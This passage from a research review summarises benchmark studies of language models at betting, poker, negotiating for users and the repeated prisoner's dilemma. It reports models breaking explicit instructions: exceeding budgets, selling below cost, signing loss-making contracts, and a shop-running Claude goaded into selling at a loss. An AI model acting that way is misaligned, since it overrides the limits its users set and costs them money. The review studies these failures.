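It is less clear that the mistake hurt S1's results. Capturing a piece is often good chess even if the piece isn't the Regent, and S1 seems to have made most captures for ordinary reasons. S1 made 91 captures on turns when it had named at least two candidate squares for the Regent. The captured piece stood on one of those squares only 24 times, about as often as expected by chance. In one game, S1 gave two squares a 70% and a 20% chance of holding the Regent and gave a third square no chance. It then captured a piece on the third square for tactical reasons and won because that piece was the Regent. Joshi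 did not test whether S1 would have won more games with more accurate beliefs.

Other models did better, though the samples were small. When they captured a piece at 50% confidence or more, GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. S1 may be an unusually bad case, since a separate benchmark ranked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the worst calibrated of 15 models. Joshi replies that a generally overconfident model would look bad everywhere, whereas about 99% of S1's excess Brier score at captures came from high-confidence captures. This reply is weak because the Brier score squares each error, so any overconfident model's excess will come mostly from its most confident mistakes.

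### Why a good forecaster can be overconfident when it bets

Betting adds another kind of selection, because the estimate itself decides when the forecaster acts. Suppose a horse wins 10% of the time and a winning bet pays 10 times the stake, which is a fair price. A forecaster puts the horse's chance at 7% half the time and at 13% the other half, so its average estimate is exactly right. It bets only when its estimate multiplied by the payout is above 1:

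$$0.07 \times 10 = 0.7 \qquad\qquad 0.13 \times 10 = 1.3$$

The forecaster therefore bets only when its estimate is 13%, and the horse wins 10% of those races. The forecaster expects to gain 30% of its stake on average but only breaks even. If the racetrack keeps 20% of the money, the payout falls from 10 to 8 times the stake. The forecaster still bets at 13%, because $0.13 \times 8 = 1.04$, and now loses 20% of its stake on average.

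That forecaster is right on average but not calibrated, since the horse wins 10% of the time whatever probability the forecaster states. Even a calibrated forecaster has the same problem if the odds reflect information it lacks. Suppose it gives two horses a 10% chance each, when one has a 15% chance and the other 5%. Its forecasts are calibrated over the pair because the true chances average 10%. At fair odds, the better horse pays about 6.7 times the stake and the worse one pays 20 times. The forecaster rejects the better horse, because $0.10 \times 6.7$ is below 1, and backs the worse one, which wins half as often as it expects.

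### Horse races with the odds hidden

*JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern with real horse races. It gave 29 models the records of 324 Japanese races from early 2024, in date order, with the horses' names disguised and the odds hidden. Each model wrote a program to forecast the races, and nine of the models also forecast each race directly in a second version of the test.

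The models did not choose any bets. Xie and colleagues' software simulated bets afterwards on each model's top pick, at the official payouts. If the model gave its pick a chance $q$ and the last odds before the race paid $O$ times the stake, the software bet whenever $qO$ was above 1. It staked this share of the available money, up to a limit of 1%:

$$\frac{qO - 1}{O - 1}$$

This is the Kelly rule, which stakes more when the bettor's supposed advantage is larger. For the horse at 13% and odds of 10, the formula gives $0.3/9$, or 3.3%, which the limit cuts to 1%. The limit applied to 96% of the bets, so nearly all were for 1% of the money.

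When the models forecast directly, seven of the nine were underconfident about their top picks across all races. On the bets the rule selected, all nine were overconfident, whether they forecast directly or through a program. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, gave its top picks an average 17.9% chance of winning, and 22.1% won. It gave the selected bets an average chance of 17.5%, but only 7.2% won.

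GLM-5.3-Flash did even worse. It gave the 422 bets it selected an average 16.8% chance of winning, which implies about 71 wins, but only 22 (5.2%) won. It lost 56% of the money it staked. Equal stakes on every bet would have lost 55%, so the loss came from its choice of bets rather than their size.

All 29 models lost money on average under the Kelly rule, including Claude Opus 5.5 (−21.2%) and GPT-6 Astra (−3.2%), although 25 of them forecast better than a uniform guess. The racetrack keeps about 20% of the money bet, so a bettor has to forecast much better than the other bettors to profit. GPT-6 Astra's programs typically gave the winner about 1.7 times the chance that a uniform guess would, compared with about 2.1 times for the final odds.

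False confidence also made forecasts worse, apart from its effect on betting. One program by Kimi K3 gave its top picks an average chance of 53.9%. After a day of results, the model revised the program, lowering this average to 29.3% without changing any top pick. Over the run, the typical chance given to the winner rose from about 1.1 to 1.5 times a uniform guess. The loss before the revision therefore came from overconfidence, not from picking the wrong horses.

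The overconfidence on selected bets came from forecasting errors combined with a harness that hid the odds from the models and then used them to choose the bets. When Xie and colleagues showed the odds to five models, the forecasts became almost identical to the market's. Without the odds, the forecasts in each run made 2,200 to 2,500 horses look underpriced, and bets on those horses lost 40% to 48%. With the odds, three of the five models' forecasts produced no such bets. Even with the odds, a fixed bet on each top pick lost 22% to 25%, because the top pick was nearly always the favourite.

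These odds came from records of past races and could not respond to anything a model did, so the losses don't measure how much an opponent who studied the model's errors could win from it.

### Football forecasts at the 2026 World Cup

Two studies of the 2026 men's football World Cup did not find overconfidence. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches about a day before kickoff. The models could search the web, gave a probability for each side winning and for a draw, and chose a virtual bet of up to $100. All four were underconfident about their top picks, which won more often than the models had estimated.

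Much of this underconfidence came from the tournament. Ding and colleagues grouped the matches by the favourite's chance of winning according to the bookmakers' odds. Favourites with a chance of about 48% won 62% of the time, and those with a chance of about 62% won 78% of the time, so the odds were underconfident too. The models' probabilities closely followed the odds (correlations of 0.97 to 0.99), so their calibration is little evidence of how they would judge matches without a market to consult.

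In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on the same matches, without betting, and found no consistent bias in the models' probabilities. They averaged the models' forecasts before checking calibration, which could hide one model's overconfidence, though the forecasts were very similar. They also checked all three outcomes of each match, whereas Ding and colleagues checked only the most likely one. The half of the forecasts made without web search were only slightly less accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.535 compared with 0.512 for the others.

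A model that is well calibrated on its top picks can still bet badly, because it may bet on something other than those picks. In Ding and colleagues' study, the models picked the same most likely outcome in 92% of matches but had very different betting results.

| Model | Number of bets | Share against the market favourite | Return on those bets | Return on all bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | 58% | −24% | −18.1% |
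| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 36% | −14% | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | 14% | −12% | +3.7% |
| Grok | 104 | 5% | +33% | +10.3% |

According to the paper's text, betting against the market lost money for all four models, but Grok made a profit on its five such bets. Claude was the only model to lose money overall. It mentioned the odds in every forecast but bet against the favourite more than half the time, and it tended to stake more when it was less confident.

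Because the three probabilities for a match add up to 100%, a forecast that is too low for the favourite is too high for the draw and the underdog combined. Claude's forecasts were underconfident about favourites, and it often bet on draws and underdogs, so it put much of its money on outcomes it overrated. This resembles the selection in the horse races, except that Claude could see the odds and chose the bets itself, so its choice of bets was at fault as well as its estimates.

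One tournament is weak evidence for this. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match of this World Cup would have returned about 10%, so bets against favourites tended to lose money. Those bets might have made money in a tournament with more upsets.

### Poker against trained programs

In poker, the opponent wins the chips that the model loses. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, had eight models play four poker programs at Leduc Hold'em and at limit Texas hold'em, in which the bet sizes are fixed. Three of the programs were trained by reinforcement learning, and the fourth was a solver that approximates an equilibrium (CFR+ in Leduc, DeepCFR in Texas hold'em). Each pairing played 50 deals twice, swapping seats to reduce the effect of luck. The table shows how many chips five of the models won or lost over those 100 hands.

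| Model | Leduc, average against all four | Leduc, against the solver | Texas hold'em, against the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −135.6 | −114 | −323.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9.1 | −25 | −57.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +14.0 | −24 | −205 |
| GPT-4o | +9.0 | −8 | −167 |
| o4-mini | −2.6 | −8 | −117 |

All eight models lost to both solvers. Some of the margins are small. A loss of 8 chips over 100 hands of Leduc could easily be luck, since a single hand can be worth up to 14. The losses in Texas hold'em are larger. The solvers play a fixed strategy and don't look for an opponent's weaknesses, so a player who looked for them could win more from the same models.

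Dai and colleagues read the models' reasoning to learn why they lost and found three faults. Models sometimes got the facts wrong by misjudging the odds. GPT-4o called a king and a ten a weak hand and preferred to fold, although a calculator gave it about a 60% chance of winning. Models also relied on rules of thumb instead of working out what hands the opponent might hold. Finally, they sometimes didn't act on their own conclusions. Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that a three and a ten was not a strong hand and that folding was best, then raised.

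GPT-4.1-mini scored 20 samples of reasoning from each of five models to measure how common these faults were, rating each fault from 0 to 2, with 2 being best. In Leduc, scores for acting on the stated reasoning ranged from 1.53 to 1.87, while scores for getting the facts right ranged from 0.18 to 1.73, so misjudging the hand was a bigger problem for the weakest models than failing to follow through. These scores are rough because the samples were small and GPT-4.1-mini was also one of the models it scored. It gave itself the best factual score in Leduc but still lost to the solver.

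### Skill and winnings at a table of seven models

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) tested newer ones by seating seven models at one table for 50 no-limit Texas hold'em tournaments of 20 hands each. It also scored each model from 0 to 1 on nine skills, including bluffing, reading opponents, choosing bet sizes, and getting the cards and odds right.

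Claude Opus 4.6 won the most virtual chips, finishing $15,730 ahead, but ranked fifth of the seven models in average skill score. Grok 4 had the highest average skill score and came second in chips, with a gain of $3,705. Kimi K2 Thinking lost the most, at $12,558. No model led on more than two skills.

Singla and colleagues conclude that ranking the models by winnings misrepresents their abilities. The results could also mean that an unweighted average of nine scores is a poor measure of poker skill. Luck also affects winnings. The standard deviation of Claude's result per tournament was $715, so the standard error of its total over 50 tournaments is about $5,060. Claude's lead is about three times its standard error and Kimi's loss about four times. Grok's gain is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be luck.

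We can't tell from the profile which fault lost the chips. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score for factual accuracy and still finished $2,095 down, though that loss is also within the range of luck. The "bet-sizing calibration" score compares a model's bet sizes with a solver's, so it doesn't measure whether the model's probabilities are right.

Singla and colleagues also tested part of the harness by letting models keep their notes from an earlier tournament. GPT's average result improved by about $115 per tournament and Kimi's fell by about $109, but with only ten tournaments per comparison, neither change was statistically significant.

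### Better play from a better harness

The harness had a much clearer effect in *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), which had models play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard, a strong program designed to play the equilibrium. The table gives the average result per hand in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
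|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |

PokerSkill is a set of rules that sits between the game and the model. Before each decision, a program works out what kind of hand the model has, what the shared cards look like and what can be inferred from the betting so far. It then adds to the prompt only the advice that fits the situation, and limits the model to actions that the rules classify as reasonable. The advice covers about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand.

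Li and colleagues believe that models know the principles of poker but apply the wrong one during play, which would be a failure to choose the right action. But their own example suggests a simpler fault, which is misreading the hand. Claude Opus 4.6 described its hand as a worthless king and queen when it held a four and a seven, which gave it at least three fours. PokerSkill gives the model the class of its hand, advice and a restricted set of choices all at once, so the overall improvement doesn't show which of these helped.

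The paper's title claims expert-level play "without Training or Solvers", and PokerSkill indeed adds no training and consults no solver during play. But expert players wrote its advice, drawing on years of studying equilibrium strategy, and included tables of how often to play each starting hand, so much of the system's knowledge comes indirectly from solvers.

The claim of expert play rests partly on a comparison with Slumbot, an older poker program that loses 194 ± 41 to GTO Wizard. With PokerSkill, all three models lose less than Slumbot does, but they still lose to GTO Wizard. Two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already had smaller average losses than Slumbot with an ordinary prompt.

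Dai and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to consult a solver during play, requesting the solver's recommended action and figures such as the chance of winning. In Leduc, this version lost 3 chips to the solver over 100 hands, compared with 68.5 for the original model. Most of the skill came from the solver, so this result doesn't show that the model learned to judge its hands.

### One comparison before and after reinforcement learning

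Among these studies, only Dai and colleagues' work with Qwen2.5-7B compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. In addition to the version that consults a solver, they trained three versions to play unaided. One was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward based on how a solver rated each action against the alternatives. The other two first imitated about 5,000 examples of expert play with written reasoning. They then went through reinforcement learning, one with rewards based on the solver's ratings and the other with rewards based only on the results of its games. For Leduc, the table gives average chips over 100 hands against each of the four programs and the judge's scores from 0 to 2.

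| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Chips | Professional reasoning | Correct facts | Acts on its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −73.0 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 |
| Solver's ratings only | −59.3 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.64 |
| Imitation, then game results | −111.6 | 1.89 | 0.88 | 1.66 |
| Imitation, then solver's ratings | −44.8 | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 |

The first two rows differ only in reinforcement learning, and the gain of about 14 chips between them is small enough to be luck. The improvement was clearer in Kuhn poker, a simpler game with only three cards. The original model lost 36 chips on average, and the three trained versions finished between −1.5 and +5.3.

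The version rewarded for game results lost more in Leduc than the original model, although its reasoning got twice the judge's score for sounding professional. Its factual claims were hardly more accurate, so it had learned to write like an expert without getting better at judging its cards. Dai and colleagues did not include a version trained only by imitation in this comparison, so we can't tell whether imitation or reinforcement learning made the play worse.

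The original Qwen2.5-7B had already been post-trained, so the experiment shows what extra training on poker does, but not whether the first round of post-training caused the model's mistakes.

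## Do models lose value when they bargain for someone?

In poker, one player's gain is another's loss, but a sale can leave both sides better off. Suppose a buyer thinks a bicycle is worth 100, and the seller would rather keep it than take less than 60. These figures are their reservation prices, the worst price each of them should accept. The difference between them, 40, is the surplus from a sale, and the price $p$ divides it:

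$$(100 - p) + (p - 60) = 40$$

At a price of 80, each side gains 20. A deal is individually rational if it leaves neither side worse off than no deal, so any price from 60 to 100 qualifies. At 110, the buyer loses 10 and the seller gains 50. The total gain is still 40, so a study that measured only the total would miss the buyer's loss.

A model selling a bicycle for its owner can fail the owner in different ways. If it accepts 65 from someone who would have paid 100, it has got a poor price. If the owner ruled out anything below 60 and the model takes 55, it has broken an instruction. The model may also accept 65 as a deliberate concession, perhaps because the buyer pleaded poverty. This is a failure only if the owner didn't want such generosity.

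### A simulated consumer market

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with each other over 50 real products from electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer's prompt asked for the lowest possible price, set a budget and said not to reveal it unless necessary. The seller had to make as much profit as possible without selling below cost.

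Each product had five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no price can satisfy both sides, so the right choice is to end the negotiation. The table shows how often each model broke its limit.

| Model | As buyer, exceeded the budget | As seller, sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
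| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

All the overspending came from the three budgets below the retail price, so these averages understate the risk for a user with little money. Stronger negotiators also weren't consistently better at staying within budget. The strongest overall, o3, won the largest discounts as a buyer but exceeded its budget far more often than GPT-4o-mini did.

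As buyers, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Qwen models sometimes paid more than the retail price when their budget allowed it. A buyer who can get the product elsewhere at the retail price has no reason to pay more. The budget is the most the buyer can spend, which may be well above its reservation price.

Zhu and colleagues read a sample of these conversations and found that overpayment often followed early disclosure of the buyer's budget. The seller asked for the budget, the buyer named it, and the seller moved its offers towards that number. The researchers did not run the same negotiations with and without the disclosure, so the size of its effect is unknown.

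Buyers also bargained less when they had more to spend, often accepting the first price that fell within the budget. The average discount shrank as the budget grew, and was nearly 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't buy without a discount.

Some negotiations ran for 30 rounds without a deal or a rejection, which Zhu and colleagues counted as deadlocks. These occurred mostly with weaker models on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. The buyers often kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum. A deadlock wastes computing time, but it costs the user less than a purchase above the budget would.

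### What a weaker negotiator loses

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of unequal skill using DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. They compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing. The table shows five of the pairings.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail price | Average payment, compared with R1 against R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
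| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

A weak seller lost much more than a weak buyer, and this held across the full set of pairings. The choice of seller changed the average discount by 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while the choice of buyer changed it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

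The last column measures revenue, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as the seller earning up to 14% less. Profit falls by more, because the seller still pays for the product. If a product retails at 100 and costs the seller 60, a discount of 6.1% leaves a profit of 33.9 and a discount of 17.4% leaves 22.6, which is a third less. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so property dominates that column, and the discounts are a better guide to ordinary purchases. GPT-3.5 was an old model by 2025, and two current models may be more evenly matched.

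### Knowing what the other side wants

A seller who learns the buyer's priorities should be able to get a better deal. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with negotiations over a car. Buyer and seller had to agree on ten terms, such as the price, delivery time, model and warranty. Random weights determined how much each term mattered to each side. In some trials, one or both sides also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

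The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, with 100 trials for each arrangement. A side scores 1 for its ideal contract and 0 at its walk-away point, which is as bad as the worst contract it could sign.

| Who received the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

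When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did slightly worse. The seller's drop of 0.044 is less than two standard errors, so it could be chance, but an informed seller should have gained.

These scores appear to be averages over completed deals. If each failed negotiation counts as 0, informing the seller changes the buyer's average from about 0.57 to 0.56 and the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31. The buyer then no longer gains, and the informed seller does even worse.

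The seller may have ignored the list, or it may have understood the list and still bargained badly. To find out which, Cosentino and colleagues analysed each turn. They had a language model read the negotiating model's written reasoning and extract its beliefs about the other side, such as that the buyer wants faster delivery. A belief was correct if it named one of the other side's five most important terms and the right direction. Models with the list in their prompts passed roughly 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, which mostly shows that they used the list in their reasoning. Models without the list also did better than chance, so they must have inferred something from the conversation.

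To measure how a model acted, Cosentino and colleagues compared each of its offers with its previous one. They calculated how far the offer moved towards what the model believed the other side wanted ($c$) and how far it moved towards the model's own top priorities ($g$):

$$c = \sum_f \max(0,\, d_f\,\Delta_f) \qquad\qquad g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in a term on a scale from 0 to 1. The direction $d_f$ is +1 if, by the model's estimate, the other side wants more of term $f$, and −1 if the other side wants less. The $\theta_k$ are the model's own $K$ largest weights.

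Suppose a seller believes that the buyer wants faster delivery and cuts the delivery time by 0.2, so $c = 0.2$. The seller's own top two priorities are the price and the down payment. If it raises the price by 0.1 in the same offer, $g = 0.05$, and it has traded faster delivery for a higher price. If it changes neither the price nor the down payment, $g = 0$, and it has given the faster delivery away.

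The models mostly gave things away, typically gaining almost nothing or losing value when they moved towards the other side's wishes. In the trials where only one side had the list, that side got the least in return. Sellers tended to accommodate what they believed the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to hold back what they believed the seller wanted. With the list, sellers therefore knew more accurately what to give up.

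This measure can miss a fair exchange, because a seller might concede in one offer and get something in return in the buyer's next offer. The final contracts suggest that sellers rarely did get something in return. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't, less than $1,000 apart.

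In the 123 trials that involved a sedan, the final price closely tracked the first price anyone proposed and was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. This is consistent with anchoring, which also appeared when Prasad and Nguyen told debaters their odds. However, Cosentino and colleagues did not assign the opening prices at random, so the pattern doesn't prove that changing the opening price would change the final one.

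The researchers also tried to fix the problem with a template that required the model to name something to concede and something to demand in return before each offer. When both sides were informed, the template did not make the contracts more efficient. Failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, though a difference of seven in a hundred could be chance. Stating a trade in one offer was apparently not enough to make the two sides' offers fit together over several turns.

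### Value that neither side gets

A negotiator can also lose value that the other side doesn't gain. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which two parties divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first party values a unit of A at 2 and a unit of B at 1, and the second has the opposite values. If they split both goods evenly, each gets $50 \times 2 + 50 \times 1 = 150$. If each takes all of the good it prefers, each gets 200, so the even split loses a quarter of the possible value even though it looks fair.

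Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 free-form negotiations of this kind with each of two small Llama models, varying the values between trials. Completed deals captured 75% and 76% of the possible value on average, about what even splits would give in the example. Requiring formal offers raised the average to 84% for the larger model but made no difference for the smaller one.

Stronger models also leave value unclaimed. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) built AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flat rental. The parties negotiate a price together with other terms, such as the length of a lease. The price only moves money between them, but the other terms can create value when one side cares about them more than the other does. Across the five models tested, deals captured on average between 57% (InternVL3-38B) and 67% (Gemini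 3.1 Pro) of the maximum joint surplus. The models had little difficulty reaching a deal, since at most 8.2% of any model's negotiations ran out of time.

The benchmark's main score makes the models look worse than this. Gemini had the highest score, at 42.3 out of 100, but the score also rewards an even split. A perfectly efficient deal in the first round scores 49 if the buyer gets 90% of the surplus and the seller 10%. A buyer's agent that bargains hard for its user will lower the score, so the share of the joint surplus is a better measure of wasted value.

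Before each message, AgenticPay's agents write down an estimate of the other side's limit and tactics. Removing this step lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's score by 3.5 points with one buyer and one seller, and by 5.7 points in markets with more participants. Thinking about the other side can therefore improve a deal as a whole, though it did not help the informed seller in the car negotiations. Scores averaged 30.7 in the larger markets and 36.4 in the simpler tasks. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace also simulates competing buyers and sellers, but Liu and colleagues classify it as lacking contracts with several terms, which are needed to measure this kind of waste.

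### A supply contract with a known solution

In most of these studies, researchers could calculate the best contract but not the best way to bargain for it. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used a game with a known solution. A supplier makes goods for 30 each, and a retailer sells them for 60. The retailer knows whether demand will be high (80 units on average) or low (40), while the supplier knows only that the two are equally likely. They negotiate a quantity $q$ and a total payment $T$. With demand $D$, their expected profits are

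$$\text{retailer: } 60\,\mathbb{E}[\min(D,q)] - T \qquad\qquad \text{supplier: } T - 30q$$

When demand is high, the best quantity is 80 units. These cost 2,400 to make and bring in about 4,560, allowing for the times when demand falls short of 80. The surplus is about 2,160, and any payment between 2,400 and 4,560 is individually rational.

The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays its best response given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly from the other's offers. If the supplier goes first, it makes an offer that a high-demand retailer accepts immediately. A low-demand retailer makes a counteroffer, and the two sides agree in the second round. If the retailer goes first, the two sides agree immediately.

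Liang and Xu tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself, for a total of 2,160 negotiations.

| Models | Agreement | Rounds | Share of possible surplus | Share after the cost of delay | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, such as GPT-4o-mini | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Mid-tier, such as GPT-5-mini | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
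| Flagship, such as GPT-5.2 | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Bayesian benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | – |

Better models found better contracts and almost never accepted a loss, but they didn't reach agreement any faster. Part of the delay came from poor opening offers. Suppliers who went first proposed 60.5 units on average, roughly midway between the two levels of demand. That quantity suits neither kind of retailer and doesn't help the supplier find out which kind it faces.

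How much this delay reduces profit depends on the assumed discount factor. The prompts gave each side a factor between 0.4 and 0.9, which multiplies its profit in every round after the first. A profit in the third round is worth 81% of its original value at a factor of 0.9 but only 16% at 0.4. Across all the models, discounting lowered the captured share from 95.4% to 66.2%. Liang and Xu treat the discounting as a stress test, since a round between two models takes seconds and may cost a real company very little.

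Loss-making contracts are a more practical concern. The prompts told both sides to reject any contract with a negative expected profit, so each of these contracts broke an instruction. The likely cause is bad arithmetic, though the model may also have failed to check the rule. In 79% of these contracts, the retailer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. Among the three baseline models, 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in a loss-making contract, compared with 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's and 2.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B are the only models in the study that don't reason before answering, but they are also the oldest, so either difference could explain their higher rates. A simple program that checks the profit before signing would catch these errors in any model.

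Loss-making contracts accounted for only 0.6 of the 4.6 percentage points by which the models fell short of the full surplus. As with the bicycle sold for 110, overpaying mostly moves money to the other side.

Even in profitable deals, the side with the stronger position did not take full advantage of it. When delay reduced the retailer's payoff much more than the supplier's, the retailer's benchmark share of the surplus was about 13%, but it got 40.2%. In the reverse case, its benchmark share was about 91%, but it got 70.9%. Both splits were closer to even than the equilibrium, which benefits a user with little patience but hurts a patient one.

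The split also depended on which company made the model. In self-play, where a model bargains with a copy of itself, the retailer averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Liang and Xu point out that this variation doesn't fit the idea that human-feedback training makes all models favour the buyer. When flagship models from different companies met, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the surplus as a supplier, the least of the three. It was as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in self-play, so a model that finds good contracts can still get a poor price for its user.

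### Running a real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial, run with the AI safety company Andon Labs, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 operated a small automated shop for real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model managed stock, set prices and talked to customers through the office's messaging service. The programmer Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes an instruction in the model's prompt to generate profits and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

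According to a second report that Anthropic published in December 2025, mischievous employees goaded the model into selling the shop's products at a substantial loss, especially tungsten cubes. A sale below cost is not individually rational for the shop, and the model had an explicit goal of making a profit, so these sales were failures whatever the motive. The remedy, however, depends on the motive. If the model hadn't checked what the cubes cost, it needed better records, but if it knew the cost and sold them cheaply to please a customer, it needed a firm minimum price or different training. The losses alone don't show which it was. Ordinary customers might also have cost the shop less than employees who were trying to trick the model.

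The technology news site The Decoder reported that the shop became profitable in the second phase and that weeks with negative margins were largely over. By then, Anthropic had switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, opened shops in New York and London, and built a more complex system that included an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Because of these other changes, the improvement can't be credited to the newer models alone.

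In another Anthropic trial, Project Deal, Claude agents traded real personal belongings on behalf of employees, with no human involvement in individual deals. According to Liang and Xu, the more capable agents sold for higher prices and bought for lower ones. Liang and Xu found the same advantage when GPT-5.2 bargained with the weaker GPT-5-mini, but Qwen3-Max did poorly, so the advantage may not hold between models from different companies.

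## Can an opponent learn to exploit or deceive a model?

An opponent that meets the same model repeatedly can learn how it responds and plan around it, whereas most opponents in the poker and bargaining studies weren't looking for one model's weaknesses. Researchers often study this kind of adaptation with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose over many rounds, see each other's past moves and add up their points. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses these payoffs, with the first player's points given first.

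| First player's move | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is always better in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but over many rounds a player can make cooperation worthwhile by rewarding it. Tit-for-tat does this by cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) also requires the combined payoff when one player exploits the other (5 + 0) to be less than the combined payoff when both cooperate (3 + 3). Otherwise, the players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

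The next table shows the totals over ten rounds, with the opponent's points first.

| Opponent's strategy | Against a player who always cooperates | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| Always defect | 50, 0 | 14, 9 |
| Cooperate until the last round, then defect | 32, 27 | 32, 27 |

Compared with always cooperating, constant defection gains the opponent 20 points against an unconditional cooperator but loses 16 against tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat can't retaliate after the last round, so the opponent can still gain a little by defecting only then. If both players know which round is last, they should both defect in it. Cooperating in the ninth round then can't secure cooperation in the tenth, so they should defect in the ninth too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round and leads to defection from the start.

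### How models play the repeated game

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The models also ended their ten-round games differently. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the tenth, while people in similar experiments usually do so 10% to 20% of the time. Cooperating in the last round gives up 1 point against a defector and 2 against a cooperator, a small loss compared with the 27 points earned from nine rounds of mutual cooperation. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not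 apply backward induction.

A developer's earlier models are a poor guide to how its next one will play. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran evolutionary tournaments, in which successful strategies become more common over time. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperators and punished defectors, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating, with catastrophic results in hostile groups. In Affonso's data, this difference reverses as the models get newer. Cooperation rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% in 2.5 Flash and 56.8% in 3 Flash, while it fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. The larger GPT-5.4 was back at 48.4%.

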